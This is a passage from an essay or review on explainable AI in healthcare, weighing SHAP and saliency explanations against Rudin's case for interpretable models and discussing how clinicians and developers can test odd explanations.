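Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, challenge the idea of discarding implausible models. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients in whom age and smoking caused kidney disease and insulin did not, then trained a model to detect the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model worked well. Given one patient with the disease and one without, it gave the sick patient the higher risk about 80% of the time. But SHAP showed that insulin raised the predicted risk more than anything else, that smoking hardly mattered, and that being older lowered the risk.

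SHAP had described real patterns in the data, even though a doctor might well reject this model as absurd. The model had no record of who was diabetic, but insulin prescriptions indicated diabetes, which causes kidney disease. Smoking added little information beyond high blood pressure. Kidney disease puts people in hospital, but old people may be there for many other reasons, so a young hospital patient is more likely to have the disease than an old one. An odd explanation may therefore reveal a shortcut that will fail elsewhere, or a pattern that is reliable among similar patients. Medical intuition often can't show which it is, but testing the model on new patients can.

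Rudin would avoid misleading explanations by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions when a readable model will do. Her case depends on the claim that readable models are usually just as accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Reading the models led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, entrants were asked to build a black box and explain it, but readable models performed as well as black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

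She also argues on theoretical grounds that a finite dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, which she calls the Rashomon set, and that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Simplicity also prevents mistakes in use. If each of COMPAS's 130 or so factors has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

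Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She accepts that readable models take more expertise and harder computation to build, that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy, and that too broad a rule could discourage useful products.

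Rudin's argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful features, such as age or past arrests, where most of her evidence comes from. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples and are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. The comparison is faithful because it is part of the network's calculation, but a person still has to work out what the two patches have in common. In her caption for one such explanation, Rudin writes that the network "seems" to be comparing the heads of two sparrows. Carriero and colleagues add that people who read a model directly can still mistake its patterns for causes. Someone who saw the insulin rule in a three-line model could misunderstand it just as badly.

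The remaining option is to use post hoc methods only to suggest ideas, which are then tested. Atrey and colleagues recommend this, calling saliency maps an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. The argument for this is that a heatmap is easy to produce and sometimes points to a fault nobody had thought of, and that a wrong idea does little harm if it is then tested.

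The 2025 appraisal goes further and would keep explanations in clinical use, alongside validation and with trained users, though it agrees that a simple, readable model is preferable where possible. It compares explanations to p-values, which scientists still use even though many misuse them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a p-value has a known error rate when its assumptions hold, while the error rate of a doctor's reading of a heatmap is unknown until someone measures it. The appraisal is more convincing about medical records. If an explanation singles out a patient's blood glucose, the doctor knows exactly what the score refers to, whereas a coloured patch of lung could refer to several things. The appraisal suggests that regulators allow explanation techniques without prescribing one, and ask developers to justify their choice.

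Using explanations to generate hypotheses suits developers better than doctors, because developers can test the hypotheses. A developer who sees heatmap colour on the bones can edit a hundred X-rays before the model is released. A doctor with a patient waiting can't, so her hypothesis goes untested unless somebody else takes it up. Cinà and colleagues suggest that clinicians could report doubtful explanations so that others can look for a fault in the whole system. But clinicians would mostly report explanations that looked wrong. If a model relied on a scanner artefact lying over the diseased part of the lung, its heatmaps would look right, and clinicians would have no reason to report them.
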